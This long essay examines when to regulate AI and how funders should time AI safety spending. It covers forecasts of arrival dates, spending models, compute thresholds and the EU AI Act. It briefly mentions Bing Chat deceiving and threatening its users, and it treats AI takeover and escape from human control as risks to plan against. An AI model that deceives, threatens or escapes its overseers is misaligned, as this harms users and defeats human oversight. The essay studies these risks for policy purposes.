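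Companies won't follow this schedule by themselves, because they bear only part of the damage and so adopt too quickly. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ by sector or, if those are impractical, keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until experience elsewhere suggests it is safe. Bryan and Teodoridis mention the second idea with some approval, and give the example of keeping AI out of nuclear plants until its use in less sensitive industries has shown people can control it. In this model, the value of waiting supports early regulation.

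The figures of 40 and 60 years shouldn't be taken as advice. Acemoglu and Lensman stress the "huge amount of uncertainty" about their inputs, and say that faster adoption could be best if regulation could prevent misuse. Their most disputed assumption is that society learns about the danger at the same rate however few sectors use the technology. They defend this by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology becomes widespread.

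Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and examines the opposite case, in which harms come to light only when people use AI. Suppose AI brings benefits worth 1 a year but has a 30% chance of also causing damage worth 4 a year. Using it everywhere for the first year produces an expected loss of 0.2 but reveals whether it is harmful. If it is, society abandons it; if not, society gains 1 in the second year. Ignoring discounting, the two years are worth −0.2 + 0.7 = 0.5, so even a somewhat pessimistic planner should adopt AI quickly.

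If society couldn't abandon AI after discovering the harm, the same trial would lose 0.4 on average. Gans's argument for speed is therefore strongest for uses that people can give up, such as a hospital's scheduling system. It doesn't support trying out something that could escape human control.

### Evidence that nobody collects

Waiting for evidence also assumes that somebody will gather it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of proof can prevent this, because some of the most useful information exists only inside companies that have no duty to share it.

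Casper and colleagues give the example of Bing Chat, a web assistant that Microsoft announced in February 2023 and that sometimes deceived and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the decisions that had led to it, so outside researchers could learn little from the episode. Anthropic's redactions of METR's findings in November 2026 are a newer example of a company withholding evidence. Companies also have a reason not to collect such evidence in the first place. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning firms that an engineer's email about a possible design flaw could later help someone sue them.

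We can also learn little from the available evidence about dangers without precedent. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine successful flights, which helped engineers discount safety warnings before it exploded on the tenth. Cochrane writes that earlier technologies have always left time to learn and correct mistakes. He too is reasoning from a good record to the next case, although the record he cites covers centuries of inventions rather than nine flights.

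Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They concede that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 measures, including registering advanced models with the government, having outsiders assess their risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

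One objection is that the measures would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading companies have already promised to take some of the most demanding ones. Another objection is that collecting information would lead to stricter laws later. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence is supposed to influence policy.

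Casper and colleagues are probably too quick to assume that paperwork produces knowledge. Dickinson and Frazier describe the environmental impact statements that US law requires for many projects. These may cost from $250,000 to $2 million each, yet government auditors found little information about their costs and benefits. Compulsory AI audits could also be expensive without clear benefits if the agency receiving them had nobody able to judge them. Dickinson and Frazier propose "sunrise clauses", which would delay such a requirement until the agency has the staff and the tests to enforce it. Registration and incident reports need much less expertise, so Casper and colleagues' case for these is stronger.

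Both sides also accuse the AI companies of acting out of self-interest. Cochrane thinks the companies want regulation because it would keep out competitors. Casper and colleagues point to tobacco and fossil fuel firms, which delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. A company could do both, supporting the rules that hurt its rivals and demanding more evidence about the rest. Whether a company supports or opposes a rule is therefore poor evidence about whether the rule is premature.

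### What can be undone, and what waiting teaches

Much of the disagreement is about whether the rule or the technology would be harder to undo. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser call it a fallacy that governments must either regulate badly or wait dangerously long, because governments can revise their rules. They want regulators to keep learning and adjusting.

In the worked example, suppose the government could repeal the rule after a year, when only a tenth of its cost had been spent. A policy of acting now and repealing the rule if there proves to be no danger would then be worth 12 − 0.7 = 11.3 instead of 5. Waiting would be better only if less than about 5% of the preventable loss fell during that year, so even a modest risk of early harm would justify acting first.

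Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser admit that governments rarely revise rules once they agree on them. Dickinson and Frazier suggest a "sunset clause", under which a law expires unless the legislature renews it, but they doubt that legislators will do the work this requires. Some forms of AI are also easier to withdraw than others. A company can shut down a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded.

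The sides also disagree about what a year of waiting would reveal. Cochrane expects ordinary use to expose problems in time to fix them. Casper and colleagues think many will stay hidden unless the law requires companies to disclose them. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) supports that concern. It argues that scientists and private laboratories are in the best position to learn about a technology's harms early, but have little incentive to report them honestly because they often disagree with regulators about how far to develop it. Under those conditions, a government could wait a year, allow some of the harm to happen, and still learn little.

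## The case for spreading effort across arrival dates

In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord thinks that the evidence can't settle when transformative AI will arrive, and that the serious mistake is to plan as if one date were correct. In his view, people who want to act now and people who want to wait are therefore wrong to argue about whose date is right, as they often do. Someone who bets on an early date and loses has wasted the work they did, and has also given up slow projects that they never began because there seemed to be no time. Those missing projects are the opportunity cost, which is easy to overlook because they leave nothing to point to.

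### Ord's distribution

Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, so he sees a one-in-ten chance that it takes more than a century.

One reason for such a wide range is that well-informed people disagree. Anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume that experts who disagree with them are almost never closer to the truth, but if both sides are equally good judges, the other side should be closer about half the time.

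Ord also points out that forecasters known for a single date often have broad distributions themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers took as a firm prediction for that year. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord divides this forecast by US presidential term, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. On this forecast, a government that prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

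Kokotajlo's group has since moved its dates earlier, and Ord's one-in-five chance for the next five years looks low compared with the group's forecast. But the argument for spreading effort depends on there being substantial probability on both early and late dates, not on Ord's exact numbers. Even a 65% chance of arrival before 2028 leaves 35% for later.

### Hedging and betting

Ord wants people to hedge against early arrival by giving it somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. Betting on early arrival differs from hedging in degree, since it means giving early arrival so much effort that little is left for later dates.

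Suppose that each doubling of the effort aimed at a scenario adds the same amount of good. Let p be the probability of early arrival, and let λ be its relative leverage, meaning how many times more good a given effort does if transformative AI comes early than if it comes late. The best share of effort to aim at early arrival is then

λp / (λp + 1 − p).

With Ord's 20% chance of arrival within five years, the share of effort to aim at that period is 20% if effort does equal good in the early and late cases. If it does four times as much good in the early case, the share rises to half. Whether it makes sense to aim 80% of all effort at the next five years depends on the forecast. Someone with Ord's forecast would have to believe that effort does 16 times as much good in the early case, while someone who sees an even chance of arrival in that time would need to believe only that it does four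 times as much.

The formula depends on diminishing returns. If the thousandth researcher on a problem were as useful as the first, the best plan would be to put everything into whichever scenario had the larger product of probability and leverage. A single donor or researcher often faces nearly constant returns, because one person's contribution is too small to change them much. The advice to spread effort therefore applies mostly to a whole field or a very large funder. An individual who accepts it might still specialise completely in whatever work others have neglected.

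Ord thinks that governments, academics and civil society hedge too little against early arrival. He suspects that people already working on making AI go well may have gone past hedging and be betting on early arrival, but he isn't sure, because it is hard to see everything they are doing. Public totals don't help much, because they are rough and don't divide safety money by the arrival date it is meant for. *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), a talk by the head of the funding platform Manifund, put spending on AI in the hundreds of billions of dollars a year and spending on safety in the hundreds of millions. The talk also predicted that billions of dollars' worth of shares in Anthropic and OpenAI would soon become available for safety work, which makes the question of how fast to spend more pressing.

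### The slow work that a short deadline crowds out

Some work does little good in its first three years and a great deal after ten. Besides founding a research field or rising through a government department, Ord's examples include building movements, foundational research and doctorates. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) adds several more:

- outreach to school and university students;
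- support for candidates for state or junior national office, who may later hold more powerful positions;
- building a community of AI safety researchers in China.

None of these would achieve much by 2027, so a funder who was sure of that date would cut them all.

Ord uses his own books to show how much value work that takes years to have an effect keeps when the date is uncertain. He hesitated to write *The Precipice*, a book about risks to humanity's survival, because he feared that AGI was too close, but the book had time to have an influence. Afterwards he thought it was too late to write another, and he now believes he gave that argument too much weight. He estimates that a book needs five years to have an effect and that there is a one-in-five chance transformative AI comes first, so the project keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had.

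Quick projects also run some risk of finishing too late. At the constant hazard rate that matches Ord's figure, a one-year project keeps about 96% of its value, so the book has to be only about 20% better than a one-year alternative. If transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving within five years, the book has to be about 74% better. However, Ord says a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that when the best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time even after the person allows for AI timelines.

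The 80% leaves out the growth of the AI safety and governance field, which Ord considers important. Few people work in the field now compared with the number who probably will later, so an extra person can do more good today. If this growth halved the value of the book's contribution by the time it came out, the project would keep 40% of its original value instead of 80%. Ord says this effect is sometimes larger than the risk of finishing too late.

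Ord's evidence that slow work is worthwhile comes from successes. In 2009, he and the philosopher Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have joined. Ten years ago, Allan Dafoe told Ord he wanted to found a field called AI governance. Ord didn't know what the phrase meant, and the field now has hundreds of practitioners. Both cases show how growth can compound, but a fair test would also include the organisations and fields that failed after years of work.

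There is less evidence about how often short deadlines displace work of this kind. *Enough about AI timelines* describes people who gave up projects that might peak around 2029 and spent months looking for something faster, but this is one person's observation and doesn't include a count. On Ord's forecast, a project that peaks in 2029 has roughly a nine-in-ten chance of being in time, so dropping it to search for a faster one would usually be a mistake.

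A late arrival would also change which plans make sense. Large language models did not exist nine years before Ord wrote, and nine years after, different companies might lead the industry under governments that nobody can now predict. He gives the example of US controls on exports of advanced chips to China, which may preserve an American lead if transformative AI comes soon. By 2035, however, the controls would have given China 13 years and a strong motive to build its own chip industry, and might have helped it to get ahead. A precaution that helps if AI arrives early can therefore do harm if it arrives late, which is worse than being wasted.

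### Where effort has the most leverage

The main argument for concentrating on early dates is that an extra researcher may make more difference if transformative AI comes soon, because few people will have worked on its risks by then. Forethought's note compares this advantage with the advantages of having more time. It considers three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development.

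If that happens by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely be responsible, and AI will then improve very fast in a world much like the present one. If it happens in 2035, governments and businesses will have had a decade to get used to AI at its current level or better, and a Chinese developer might be in the lead. If it happens in 2045, the United States and China are about equally likely to lead, progress after automation will probably be slower, and today's safety researchers will have had twenty more years to learn and gather resources. According to the note, the effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10–25% a year. If that continued, its resources would be two to six times larger in 2035 than in 2027, though the community might also lose its energy or its money.

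Forethought separates two ways of doing good. People can reduce the chance that AI takes control from humanity, and the benefit of doing so is

reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if there is no takeover.

Or they can improve the future that follows if AI doesn't take over, for example by making it harder for a small group to seize power with AI's help. The benefit is then

improvement in that future × probability of no takeover.

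People who argue that work on short timelines has high leverage usually discuss only how much it can reduce the risk. Forethought also asks how much that reduction would be worth. For example, preventing an AI takeover in 2027 achieves less if a dictator then uses the same technology to rule the world.

Two contributors, Mia and Will, each estimated the value of a future without a takeover by multiplying four probabilities. Each probability is conditional on the problems above it in the table not occurring.

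| Estimate (Mia / Will) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group controls nearly all resources | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They reason well and can reach agreements with others | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
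| Value of the future | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

For 2027, Mia gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over every other country, and a 22% chance that a small group then seizes power there. She gives China a 10% chance of gaining the advantage, and a 50% chance of a seizure there if it does. Together these make the chance of a seizure about 24%, and the chance of avoiding one 76%. By 2035, she thinks slower progress and better preparation will have cut the American risk to 10%, but China's chance of gaining the advantage will have risen to 30%. The estimated chances of avoiding a seizure fall again for 2045, largely because China's chance reaches 50%, so readers who disagree with the two contributors about China will also disagree with this part of the result.

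Mia's estimates of the future's value are roughly three to five times as high as Will's, depending on the date, but only the ratio between dates matters for decisions about timing. The future is worth 29% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one on Mia's figures and 54% more on Will's, which Forethought summarises as 30–50%. For people who want to prevent a takeover, concentrating on 2027 therefore makes sense only if they can reduce the risk about one and a half times as much in that scenario as in the 2035 one.

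Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well meet that condition. In a short scenario, skilled people would be scarcer than money, and those who already understood the problem would be hard to replace. Funders, however, would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before the end of 2027, because it takes time to grow new organisations and train new researchers. With more time, they could expand gradually, and might eventually pay for large numbers of AI systems that do research under human control. Forethought therefore advises direct workers to lean towards the early end of a two-to-ten-year range and funders towards the late end. For people trying to improve the future in other ways, it tentatively recommends focusing on scenarios more than ten years away, mainly because humanity is more likely to have kept control in them.

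This advice leaves out how likely each scenario is. For someone who thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, the 2027 scenario would deserve priority only if they could reduce risk 2.6 to 3.1 times as much in it as in the 2035 scenario.

Forethought calls the work a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions. Its contributors describe many of the numbers as "illegible guesses" and say that estimates made on another day could easily have ranked the short scenario first. The arithmetic also seems to contain an error, since Mia's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14. Correcting it would reduce the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to 75%. The ranking would stay the same, but a 30% difference between guesses like these is too small to justify moving money. The different advice for workers and funders is better supported,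 because it depends mostly on how long it takes to spend money well.

### How fast to spend

A funder who accepts a broad forecast still has to decide how much to spend this year. Cook and Corlouer (2022) built a model to calculate this in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. In the model, one funder controls all the money set aside for reducing AI risk and can spend it on research or on influence over AI developers. Unspent money earns a return.

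Research and influence together make up the world's preparedness. The probability that AGI goes well, Q, follows an S-shaped curve: preparedness makes little difference when it is very low or very high, and a large difference in between. The funder chooses a spending schedule that maximises

∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) dt,

where p(t) is the probability that AGI arrives at time t and d is a discount rate for other disasters that could make the work irrelevant. In words, the funder works out the chance of success for every possible arrival date and takes an average weighted by how likely each date is.

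Cook and Corlouer started the funder with $4 billion, which earned 20% a year at first and 8.5% eventually. They set d at 2%. Doubling a year's research spending produced only 1.23 times as much new research, and doubling spending on influence produced 1.15 times as much. Influence also faded, losing half its value in about 2.8 years. The best average spending for 2022–2030, as a share of the funder's money each year, came out roughly as follows:

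| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

Shorter timelines call for faster spending in every row. A harder problem also calls for faster spending when time is short, but with decades available, a funder facing a hard problem does better to let the money grow until there is enough to reach the steep part of the S-curve.

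At the time, funders were spending at most about 3% a year. For a problem of medium difficulty, the best schedule improved the discounted chance of success by 39%, 15% and 12% for the three dates, compared with spending a constant 4% a year. The best schedule was typically 5–15% better than spending only what the investments earned. These gains are proportional, so a 15% gain would raise a 20% chance of success to 23%.

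The range of 5–35% comes from treating each forecast as known. In November 2022 Cook reran the model with uncertainty about nearly every input and looked for schedules that did well across many possible worlds. The best constant rate was 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. The extreme rates disappeared partly because of the added uncertainty and partly because this version let the funder spend some of the remaining money after a clear sign that AGI was close. Without that option, Cook expected the best rates to be higher.

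The inputs are now old, and some were weak from the start. Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune made up more than half of the $32.3 billion that Cook and Corlouer counted in the effective altruism community, and his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". It also leaves out safety research that other people pay for, which Cook and Corlouer expected to be its biggest weakness, especially for long timelines. Ord's median is 12 years away, which falls between the first two columns of the table when they are counted from 2022, but this comparison is too loose to give a funder a percentage.

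### What a wrong forecast costs a funder

A funder can lose more by expecting transformative AI too late than by expecting it too early. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) uses the same model to compare a short forecast, with a median of 2027, and a medium one, with a median of 2039. According to the summary, a funder who was nearly certain of the medium forecast gains 40% by switching to the short one and changing plans accordingly, while a switch in the other direction gains 20%.

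The detailed results have the opposite order. For a problem of medium difficulty, Cook gives these values for the discounted chance of success:

| | Short forecast is right | Medium forecast is right |
|---|---|---|
| Funder follows the plan for the short forecast | 0.213 | 0.127 |
| Funder follows the plan for the medium forecast | 0.178 | 0.172 |

A funder who wrongly plans for the medium forecast could gain 20% by correcting the mistake, since 0.213 is about 1.2 times 0.178. One who wrongly plans for the short forecast could gain 35%. Cook's second model, of people and skills instead of money, gives 18% and 45% respectively. He also writes that the largest gains go to people who are highly confident in short timelines but mistaken. The two percentages in his summary therefore appear to be swapped.

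If the detailed results are right, preparing too early lowers the score more than preparing too late in this model. The plan for the short forecast beats the medium plan only if the short forecast has more than a 56% chance of being right. At even odds, the short plan scores 0.170 and the medium plan 0.175. The difference is small, and a plan designed for both possibilities should do at least as well as either.

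This result doesn't show that preparing early is generally the worse error. Spending too fast does badly here mainly because Cook assumed that unspent money would grow by 20% a year at first, and the result doesn't cover laws, treaties or laboratory security. It also applies to a funder who would otherwise follow the best plan for their forecast, but real funders were spending more slowly than they would have under either plan. Cook concluded that most of them should have spent more, whichever forecast they believed.

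He also found that beliefs in the middle of the range hardly affect the result. Moving from a 40% to a 60% chance that the short forecast is right gains very little, because the best schedules for the two beliefs are similar. Most of the loss comes from being nearly certain and wrong. A funder with a broad forecast therefore has little reason to refine it further.

### Why the models disagree

Michael Dickens, who writes about how to give money effectively, has built two models with very different recommended spending rates. In the earlier one, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the rate never exceeds 5% a year. If the median arrival date for AGI is 2050, the rate peaks at 3%. If the median is a century away, the rate is zero for 50 years and about 1% a year after that. Even if the median is ten years away, the rate is 5% a year for the first decade, then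 1–2% if AGI still hasn't appeared.

The rates are this low because Dickens assumed that money left over after a safe AGI would still do good, so spending it on research gives up that later good. In an earlier draft, leftover money had no value, and spending in the model was much faster, with the entire budget used at once in some conditions. The 5% ceiling therefore depends on an assumption about what philanthropy could achieve after AGI, which nobody can check in advance.

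Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, takes the opposite view of leftover money. He assumes it will no longer matter after "the singularity", and that he would like to give equal amounts every year until then. If he knew the date was five years away, he would give 20% of his starting wealth each year, and if he knew it was ten years away, he would give 10%. If he thinks the two dates equally likely, he divides the money in half and follows both plans, giving 15% a year for five years and then 5% a year for five more. For a full distribution, the amount to give in year T is the sum of

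p(t)/t

over every year t from T onwards. With a median seven years away, the rule recommends giving about 20% of starting wealth in the first year and less each year after that.

Under this rule, a donor spreads money across every possible arrival date but still spends most heavily at the start, because every plan includes a gift this year. With a constant hazard rate that matches Ord's one-in-five chance of arrival within five years, the donor would give about 14% of the money in the first year and 44% in the first five, more than twice the probability that transformative AI arrives in that time. The donor can therefore spend fast without betting on an early date, and would still have 56% left for later.

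Dickens left investment returns out of the newer model because his usual assumption of 5% a year would hardly change the answer. A commenter objected that funds specialising in AI might earn 50–100% a year, which would favour waiting. Dickens replied that very high past returns are no reason to expect high returns in future, and that share prices should already reflect any profits from AI that are easy to foresee.

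Other donors argue that waiting has drawbacks however well the money is invested. *We need unhobbled donors* claims that a dollar spent in 2026 can buy things that a dollar in 2028 cannot, such as influence over a US administration while it is still forming its position on AI. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* responds to MacAskill's discussion of saving money for the period when AI begins to improve very quickly. Donating now starts organisations that need years to find out what works and earn trust, and gives donors practice and results to learn from. MacAskill partly agrees, since he thinks the best donations today will often be those that let people give more, and more effectively, at the crucial moment.

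Their disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because spending on a new organisation is also a kind of investment. The models mostly treat spending and saving as opposites, so they may overstate how much a funder gives up by spending early.

### Work that serves both early and late dates

The main objection to spreading effort is that if near-term work is more neglected and also builds capacity for later, a field could concentrate on early dates and lose little should the technology come late. Forethought accepts part of this objection, noting that research aimed at a short timeline builds a community that can turn to other problems if there is more time.

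A near-term project is harder to beat if it still does some good when transformative AI arrives late. For example, suppose a near-term project does 1 unit of good if transformative AI arrives within five years, which has a 20% chance, and none otherwise. Its expected value is 0.2 units. A slow project that helps only if AI arrives later must do more than 0.25 units of good in that case to beat it, since 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. Now suppose the near-term project also does 0.5 units of good if AI arrives late, because it trained people who stay in the field. Its expected value rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 units, so the slow project must do more than 0.75 units of good to beat it, three times as much as before.

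How much early work remains useful if transformative AI arrives later than expected depends on the kind of work. People keep most of their skills and organisations keep their staff, but findings go out of date. Cook and Corlouer guess that if AGI doesn't come until 2050, between 1% and 30% of research on the language models of 2022 will still be useful. Influence over a company is worth little if another company overtakes it. The value of a detailed plan for making one of today's models safe therefore depends much more on an early arrival than the value of a programme that teaches people how to study such models.

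Their second model tests how much of a field's capacity should go into immediate work. Capacity includes people, skills and trust, and it grows by 40% a year at first and 20% later. A field can let it grow or use it up in a "crunch" of direct work whose benefits soon fade. With a median arrival date of 2040 or 2050, the best plan at the start uses at most about 3% of capacity a year on crunching. With a median of 2030, it uses 5–10%, which still leaves most of the capacity to grow. These rates are probably too low for anyone forecasting today, because the model assumes almost no chance of arrival in the first few years, and Cook and Corlouer say that including some chance of it would mean more crunching at the start.

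Capacity-building of this kind supports early work only when the work trains people or creates institutions, and some slow projects have no near-term version. A doctorate in a new field, a safety community in China and a politician's first campaign for local office all take years. Each year spent waiting for the early dates to pass makes these projects more likely to finish too late, and Forethought notes that people can't always postpone work for long timelines without losing something. This is a reason to start projects that would be very valuable in the 2030s now, alongside the urgent work.

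## What happened when AI rules came before the science

Critics of early regulation predict that rules written without good evidence will aim at the wrong thing and then be hard to remove. Governments and companies have been writing rules for advanced AI since 2021, so that prediction can now be compared with what happened. The rules include legal thresholds based on computing power, the European Union's AI Act, California's two attempts at a safety law, and a policy under which Anthropic promised to pause development if its safety measures fell behind. The people behind these rules did not all expect transformative AI soon, and short timelines did not motivate most of the AI Act, so the results are better evidence about regulating an immature science than about acting on a particular forecast.

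### Thresholds based on computing power

Training an AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Each addition or multiplication of numbers with decimal points is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total for a training run is the model's training compute. As a rule of thumb, the total is six times the number of adjustable values in the model multiplied by the number of words, or pieces of words, in its training data. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion adjustable values and learned from about 300 billion words or pieces of words, so its training compute was roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

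A threshold in FLOP rests on the assumption that models trained with more compute are more capable, and that more capable models are more dangerous. Regulators like it mainly because they can apply it early. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that a developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but can test a model's abilities only afterwards and learn its effects on society only after release.

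*Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown*, published in September 2023 by The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, proposed a set of tiers for the EU's AI law. The strictest tier for general-purpose models started at 10^23 FLOP. Developers in that tier would have needed outside audits and strong cybersecurity, and would have had to promise to pause or withdraw any model they could not prove trustworthy. GPT-3 had passed 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and so had the largest version of Llama 2, a Meta model that anyone could download from July 2023, but neither had caused a catastrophe. The Future Society had not predicted that such models would cause disasters, and it described compute as a stand-in to use until better measures existed. But the threshold was already out of date when it was published, and it would have imposed the heaviest duties on models that were already in wide use.

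Proposals for the threshold in the negotiations ranged from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP, a 100,000-fold difference, according to The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (December 2023). RCG, a Spanish-speaking research group on global catastrophic risks, suggested 10^24, which only seven models then exceeded. It argued that a lower threshold would be harder to enforce and would cover less risky models. The EU settled on 10^25. The Future Society counted two models from private companies above that threshold, OpenAI's GPT-4 and possibly one from Inflection. The Brussels think tank CFG called the EU's threshold imperfect but the best method available.

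Developers have since found ways to get more ability from the same amount of training. CFG estimates that algorithms become about three times more efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP of training at the end of 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP (10^25 ÷ 3^3) three years later. A threshold set to catch that ability would now miss most of the models that have it.

Reasoning at run time makes training compute an even weaker proxy for a model's abilities. A model also uses compute when it answers a question, a process called inference, and it often gives better answers if it works for longer or makes several attempts and picks the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives an example in which an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once needs only 10^24 in one that reasons at length. It also compares existing legal regimes and finds that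 all of them count training compute and none attaches any duty to inference. Developers can also stay under a training threshold in other ways, such as by reusing parts of existing models.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) therefore recommends that any measure of a model's performance include inference. This would be hard to put into law. Training compute is a single number for each model, but the amount of inference depends on how long each user lets the model work, and the developer of a downloadable model may never know it. The paper suggests that regulators could see some of this use through cloud companies, since people who need a lot of inference often have to rent it from them, and the companies could check who their customers are.

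People disagree about whether the EU should raise or lower its threshold. Bommasani and colleagues report that the most advanced models use about four times as much training compute each year. The threshold would have to rise at the same rate, to about 6 × 10^26 after three years, to keep catching only the few most advanced models. But if the law is meant to cover every model as capable as those that worried people in 2023, the threshold would have to fall to 4 × 10^23, which is lower by a factor of about 1,700. Better science can't settle which threshold is right, because that depends on what the law is for.

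Bommasani and colleagues conclude that regulators should not use a compute threshold alone, and that it may work best as a simple first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. A filter can be wrong fairly often without doing much harm, provided that the closer examination is quick and a developer can show that its model is harmless.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 mainly as a law on product safety and individual rights. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, deciding who gets credit and controlling medical devices. These concerns would make sense even if transformative AI were fifty years away. By contrast, *Close the gates* (2023) called for hard limits on compute to prevent superhuman general-purpose AI, which it treated as a near prospect. It put the computation sufficient for a wide range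 of basic intellectual tasks at roughly 10^25 FLOP. In the AI Act, the same number only determines which developers must assess and reduce their models' larger risks.

The first draft of the EU AI Act left out large language models, as Bryan and Teodoridis noted. National governments began to fill the gap while negotiating the text. Agence Europe's *Czech Presidency of EU Council specifies European Commission's means of action* describes a compromise on general-purpose AI that governments were due to discuss in late September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* describes the resulting rules as a shift from reacting to technology towards anticipating it, but questions whether regulators can enforce them and whether they will still be suitable as the technology changes.

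Google raised a similar doubt while lobbying against the tiers. In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), it warned of "hasty and substantive changes" and said that the proposed thresholds might not be the best proxies for risk in such a young field. Google had an obvious commercial interest in lighter rules, but its point about thresholds was sound, and Bommasani and colleagues reached much the same judgement twenty months later.

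#### A threshold that was easy to change

The legislators expected the 10^25 FLOP threshold to become outdated and let the Commission change it without a new vote on the whole law. Passing the threshold creates only a presumption that a model poses "systemic risk". The Commission can also consider other evidence, including test results and the number of business users, and a scientific panel can alert it to a dangerous model below the threshold.

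The Commission has been slow to use that power. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief governments on its plans that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to contest their classification. In October, the Commission's research arm published six reports on the threshold and related questions (MLex, *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*, 2025). The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold but not work on the other criteria for systemic risk (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026).

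By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, and enforcement was due to begin in August. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. The threshold had covered about two models at the end of 2023 and would soon cover a large part of the industry. The legislators had avoided legal lock-in, but the outdated threshold remained because the officials who could replace it had not done so.

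#### Duties due before the standards

In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties. Most moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices and machinery moved from August 2027 to August 2028. According to the amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), compliance had become more burdensome than legislators had expected because the technical standards that tell companies in detail how to comply were late. So were the national authorities and the bodies that were supposed to check high-risk systems. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, had described the same delays in March.

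The legislators assumed in 2024 that two years would be enough to write standards for products and tests that were still changing. They misjudged both how mature the science was and how fast standards committees and governments work. The EU adopted the postponement on 8 July 2026, less than four weeks before the first duties were due. By then, companies that had prepared on time had paid for work that the law would not require for another 16 months, and had done it without the standards, while companies that had ignored the deadline lost nothing. Companies may therefore be slower to prepare for the new dates.

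Some of the other corrections had little to do with timing. The amending law narrows the definition of a "safety component", which was so unclear that harmless features, such as those that only improve a product's performance or convenience, risked being classed as high-risk. It also softens the duty to ensure that staff understand AI, a duty that had proved burdensome for smaller companies.

The EU also tightened the law. Apps that make realistic sexual images of people without their consent had spread since 2024, so the amending law bans them, along with AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The original law did not explicitly ban either. An early law can miss harms as well as regulate harmless activities, but because the EU already had a law, it could add these bans by amending it.

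#### What compliance costs

The available figures are forecasts, and measured costs do not appear to exist. The Future Society's compliance analysis estimated the cost of the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models, the strictest then under discussion. It assumed that a developer would need five extra employees for at least three months, an outside evaluation, technical documents and a quality management system. The total came to about €820,000 for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and €1.4 million for one trained with 10^26. The Future Society called this cost, between 1.34% and 0.07% of the total investment in the model, negligible.

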